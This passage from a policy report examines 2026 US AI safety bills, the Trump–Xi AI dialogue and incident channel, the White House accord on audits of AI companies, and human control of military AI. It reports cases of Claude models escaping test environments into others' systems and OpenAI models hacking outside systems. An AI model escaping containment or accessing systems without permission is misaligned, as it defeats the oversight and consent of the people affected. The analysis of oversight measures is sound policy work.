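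| Kill-switch bill | Ted Lieu (Democrat), Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Powerful models have a means of shutdown; Homeland Security can order its use | None until officials order a shutdown |
| Draft Senate bill | Senate negotiators | Companies owe a duty of care; the government can block unsafe models | Could delay or stop a release |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (independent), Greg Casar (Democrat) | Bans superintelligence and some earlier systems; pauses advanced development | A pause |

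Trahan said her bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, "out in the open where the public can see it", instead of in the national security agencies. The main dispute is over a clause that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Some Democrats and safety advocates oppose it, and the laws California had just passed on certifying independent AI evaluators and registering auditors give them a concrete reason. Companies would gain a single set of rules, but if those rules required little beyond publication, the country could end up with weaker oversight than before. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, also wanted to add language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

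*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft Senate bill that would require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, under a duty of care. The bill would also let officials block unsafe models, which is a stronger power because they could use it before any harm happened. It would override state laws, and it could affect the Pentagon, since a model kept off the market could not be added to GenAI.mil 30 days after release. By 29 September, bipartisan talks had stalled and it was unclear whether senators could introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

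Michael argued for calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk partly out of fear that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Lieu and Moran's proposal would require powerful models to have an off switch that a government department other than the Pentagon could order someone to use. Unless the law exempted copies on military networks or gave the Pentagon control of the switch, it would create the vulnerability Michael had warned about. An exemption would carry its own risk, because a model on a military network might also need to be shut down quickly.

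None of these four proposals would itself slow AI development, although pre-release checks could slow it briefly. Congress could also make it easier for companies to slow down together. Lau and colleagues report that four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A narrow antitrust exemption for safety agreements would remove that obstacle to Amodei's second step without forcing any company to take it. Congress could require companies to publish these agreements and let a regulator cancel them, to prevent companies from using the exemption to fix prices or shut out smaller rivals.

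### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced their bill in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

The bill lists precursors because a ban on superintelligence alone might take effect too late, since developers could discover that a model was superintelligent only after training it. Banning models that show earlier warning signs leaves a margin of safety but also covers more systems. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the ban would cover models people already use. If so, the bill would go well beyond slowing development and could interrupt military adoption, which Amodei's plan would not do.

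Stanley's phrase describes this bill better than it describes any of the company heads' proposals. An American law would bind only companies within reach of American courts, so a Chinese laboratory could carry on. Unless Congress exempted the government, the pause could also stop the Pentagon from training its own large models in its planned AI Arsenal centres. Supporters can reply that superintelligence nobody controls would give no advantage to the country that built it first, but this is persuasive only if the danger is as severe as Sanders believes.

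The bill had not become law by early December. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. Sanders still wanted the whole package. Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026) reported that he called AI a "national emergency" in an early December speech.

Casar's narrower version would leave today's chatbots alone and ban only the development that worried Coxon and Amodei. It would have to specify how much AI help is too much, because AI already helps engineers build its successors, and banning every use of it in research would stop a great deal of ordinary programming. Even this narrow ban could put the United States at a disadvantage in a race with China, because only the United States would be giving up the kind of AI most likely to make a lead permanent.

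## The Trump–Xi meetings and the White House's own course

American law cannot make a Chinese laboratory slow down, so a slowdown on both sides would need an agreement between President Trump and Xi Jinping. The two leaders met in Washington in September 2026 and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents, but they set no limit on the pace of development. According to the American side, they also agreed on a principle about military decisions.

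### Expectations for the September visit

Xi landed in Washington eleven days after Amodei published his plan. By then, fears of a catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), a preview of the visit by the Atlantic Council, a think tank. The preview doubted that the two leaders would agree to a slowdown but did not rule it out.

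American officials were aiming for less than a joint slowdown. On the weekend before the visit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials and focused on creating a channel for AI incidents, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). In his United Nations speech two days before the talks with Xi, Trump rejected international regulation of AI. A joint slowdown would almost certainly need international rules, so a deal to slow development was already unlikely when Xi arrived.

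An incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents escaped from a test at an American laboratory and broke into computers in China, Chinese officials would see an attack coming from American servers and might mistake it for the work of the US military. A quick message could explain what had happened before they retaliated. According to Mascellino, Anthropic alone had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission.

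Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which was actually a teletype line. The two governments agreed to set it up in June 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. The agreement did not limit either country's weapons. They signed a ban on most nuclear tests less than two months later, but they had already been negotiating over testing for years. A hotline makes misunderstandings less likely, but governments can keep one open for decades while still racing each other.

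### What the two governments announced

The White House published its account late on Friday 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both, and they match closely. The two countries would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange "by November" in the American text and "in November" in the Chinese one. They would also set up a channel for AI incidents.

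The most obvious difference is that the American text uses "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where the Chinese text uses "AI". Super Intelligence is now the administration's name for all artificial intelligence, and the Pentagon renamed Stanley's office to match. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, and China's foreign ministry said it valued Washington's use of the term, according to AsiaOne's *China, US agree to $38b tariff cut, AI dialogue during Xi visit* (2026).

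The new name could cause confusion. Coxon and Sanders use "superintelligence" for something nobody has built yet. A dialogue on the risks of SI, in the administration's sense, could cover only fraud and faulty chatbots and leave out the danger Coxon and Sanders had in mind.

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear how serious an incident must be to use the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The trade terms were more specific. China agreed, for example, to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said the meeting had brought "no specific new AI developments", according to Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*. He presumably was not counting the channel, which Bessent had discussed beforehand.

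The two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces and communicating during them, according to *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an AP report published by Fortune. For the Pentagon, this could matter as much as the AI channel, because the immediate danger in the spring's false alarm over the Chinese ship was a clash between the two militaries. But crisis communication works only if both sides take the call, and in February 2023 China's defense minister declined one from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

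AP judged that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make relations more durable. Other analysts thought the AI dialogue might prove to be the visit's most important result, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). They could be right, because regular meetings give officials who know the subject a place to raise harder questions, including the pace of AI development.

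### Trump's view of the danger

Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity and called the warnings a "hoax", according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). He has also said that beating China is the main thing in the AI race. Mills reports that when Trump was asked about rules for advanced AI around the time of the summit, he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main safeguard. Basu reports that on 29 September Trump promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution.

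Trump agrees with Michael that people exaggerate the danger and with Meink that the country has to win. His reliance on the Justice Department is poorly suited to accidents like those of the summer, because prosecutors act after a crime, and a company whose model escapes by accident may not have committed one.

Trump could still think talk of extinction was nonsense and agree with Xi because he wanted to avoid a war over a misread cyberattack. Xi sounded more cautious and said that AI must remain "under human control", but that principle does not commit China to developing AI more slowly.

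Any deal with China was his to make, and in September he showed no interest in one on pace.

### The accord with six companies

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Sam Altman gave the keynote at an OpenAI event that day.

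Amodei and Musk had supported a slowdown two weeks earlier, while Zuckerberg and Huang had rejected one. All four could sign because the accord covers checks on AI models and lets each company set its own pace of development.

The companies promised four layers of checks but at first gave no dates. On 3 December they agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force. The January deadlines come from *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

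| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, in training and in use; keep them from hacking other systems | Minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Have an independent outsider assess the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
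| Board committee | Have independent directors oversee the other three and receive their reports | Reviews in January 2027 |

The arrangement closely resembles how American public companies control their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors, and a board committee. Clayton knows that system well because he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The accord lacks some of that system's safeguards. The law requires public companies to have their accounts audited, and since the Enron scandal a separate board has inspected the auditors. Under the accord, an AI company hires its own auditor, and no regulator checks the auditor's work.

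The auditors will also start without an agreed standard to apply, because the companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due. This is a minor problem if the auditors spend January getting to know the company. It would be more serious if companies wrote the standards to fit what they already did.

The accord's outer layers of oversight are worth having. According to Basu, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Managers can overrule an internal team that finds a problem, but an auditor can also raise it with independent directors.

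### What is voluntary, and what affects the pace

Everything in the accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", and Faisal reports no penalty for a company that misses a deadline. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that at the signing, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. After the December meeting, a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) still called the accord "nonbinding".

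A public promise can still have some legal force. A company that falsely told customers or investors it had an independent auditor could face a claim for misleading them. The signatories also accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and they agreed to keep meeting to develop standards.

None of the four layers limits computing power, the length of a training run or how much more capable the next model may be. The accord could slow companies indirectly, because they have promised to fix any dangerous fault they find during training, and the repair may take time. OpenAI had already stopped for such a reason, and its September pause had two days left when Brockman signed.

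The accord's external auditor resembles Amodei's embedded evaluators but may be weaker, because it reports to the company's board instead of the public. Access matters most, because an auditor who sees only what the company chooses to show could not verify an agreed slowdown.

Amodei called the accord "a start". David Sacks, who had dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down on their own, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei's description is more accurate. The auditors could eventually help check a promise about the pace of AI development, but the companies would first have to make one.

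### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that SI makes, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). He counted this among the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, as Lawder and Chiacu also report.

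The principle's exact scope is uncertain. Bessent spoke of "any" military decision, while Udinmwen writes of "major" ones. This matters because an army makes thousands of small decisions a day about routes, repairs and supplies, many of which its commanders would gladly leave to software. If the principle covers only major decisions, someone has to decide whether a single drone strike is major.

"Involved" is just as vague, since it could mean that a person approves every shot, approves a list of targets in the morning, or only switches the weapon on. The Phalanx gun on American warships can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without waiting for an order, because the crew may have only seconds to respond. A strict reading of the principle would forbid using the gun this way, while under a loose reading, switching it to automatic would count as involvement and almost every weapon in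 either arsenal would pass.

The Pentagon's directive allows some autonomous weapons, so only a strict version of the Shenzhen principle would force the department to change its policy.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

The closest precedent is a narrower and clearer agreement from 16 November 2024, when President Biden and Xi met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The United States had already adopted the policy for itself in 2022, so the change was that China agreed to it.

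The 2024 statement concerned a single, easily recognised decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. It had no inspections but hardly needed them. Each government could expect the other to keep the promise, because leaders have strong reasons of their own not to let a computer start a nuclear war.

That is not true of most weapons. Any army has a reason to want drones that can attack without permission, because communications can be jammed. A drone that waits for approval looks the same from outside as one that does not, and a software update can turn the first into the second overnight. The Shenzhen principle covers much more than the Lima statement, so it needs definitions and verification more, but by the end of November neither side had explained how it would work.

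The evidence that China agreed is also stronger for some steps than for others. The Chinese government confirmed the September dialogue and incident channel in writing, and Xinhua, its state news agency, repeated both in *Urgent* (2026). The account of the November principle comes from Bessent, who had a reason to present the trip as a success. Xi's September remark about human control makes Bessent's account believable but does not settle whether the two leaders meant "any" decision or only "major" ones.

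Even a precise, verified rule on human control of weapons would not limit the pace of AI development. Two countries could keep a person in charge of every weapon while their laboratories raced to build self-improving AI. They could also slow their laboratories down and still let existing drones fire without human approval.

### Whether China would reciprocate

Stanley's argument depends on the premise that China will race ahead while the United States slows down. In the autumn, Beijing accepted a dialogue, a channel and, if Bessent is right, a principle for its own armed forces. This is evidence against the broadest version of that premise, that Beijing will not agree to anything on AI that binds both sides.

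These steps are weak evidence of whether China would join a verified slowdown, because China gave up almost nothing by accepting them. Suppose, to use invented figures, that an official thinks there is a 30% chance that China would join. Suppose also that a willing China would have had a 95% chance of accepting the September steps, and an unwilling China an 80% chance, since talking requires little and improves relations. The news from September should then raise the official's estimate to only about 34%.

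The lack of an agreement on pace is weak evidence for the Pentagon's position. Trump opposed international regulation, his negotiators worked on a hotline, and there is no sign that they offered Xi a joint slowdown. China's public hostility to Amodei's plan is better evidence, but China was responding to a company's proposal that included tighter export controls.

Chinese officials could reasonably make Stanley's argument about the United States and tell Xi that the Americans would not reciprocate. They have heard the American president reject international rules and the secretary of the Air Force say that his country cannot lose the race.

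China's conduct when cooperation has a downside for Beijing would be more informative. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and Beijing promptly told Washington through the new channel, it would be admitting an embarrassing failure to its main rival. As a smaller test, negotiators could first try to agree on what counts as an incident and how quickly to report it.
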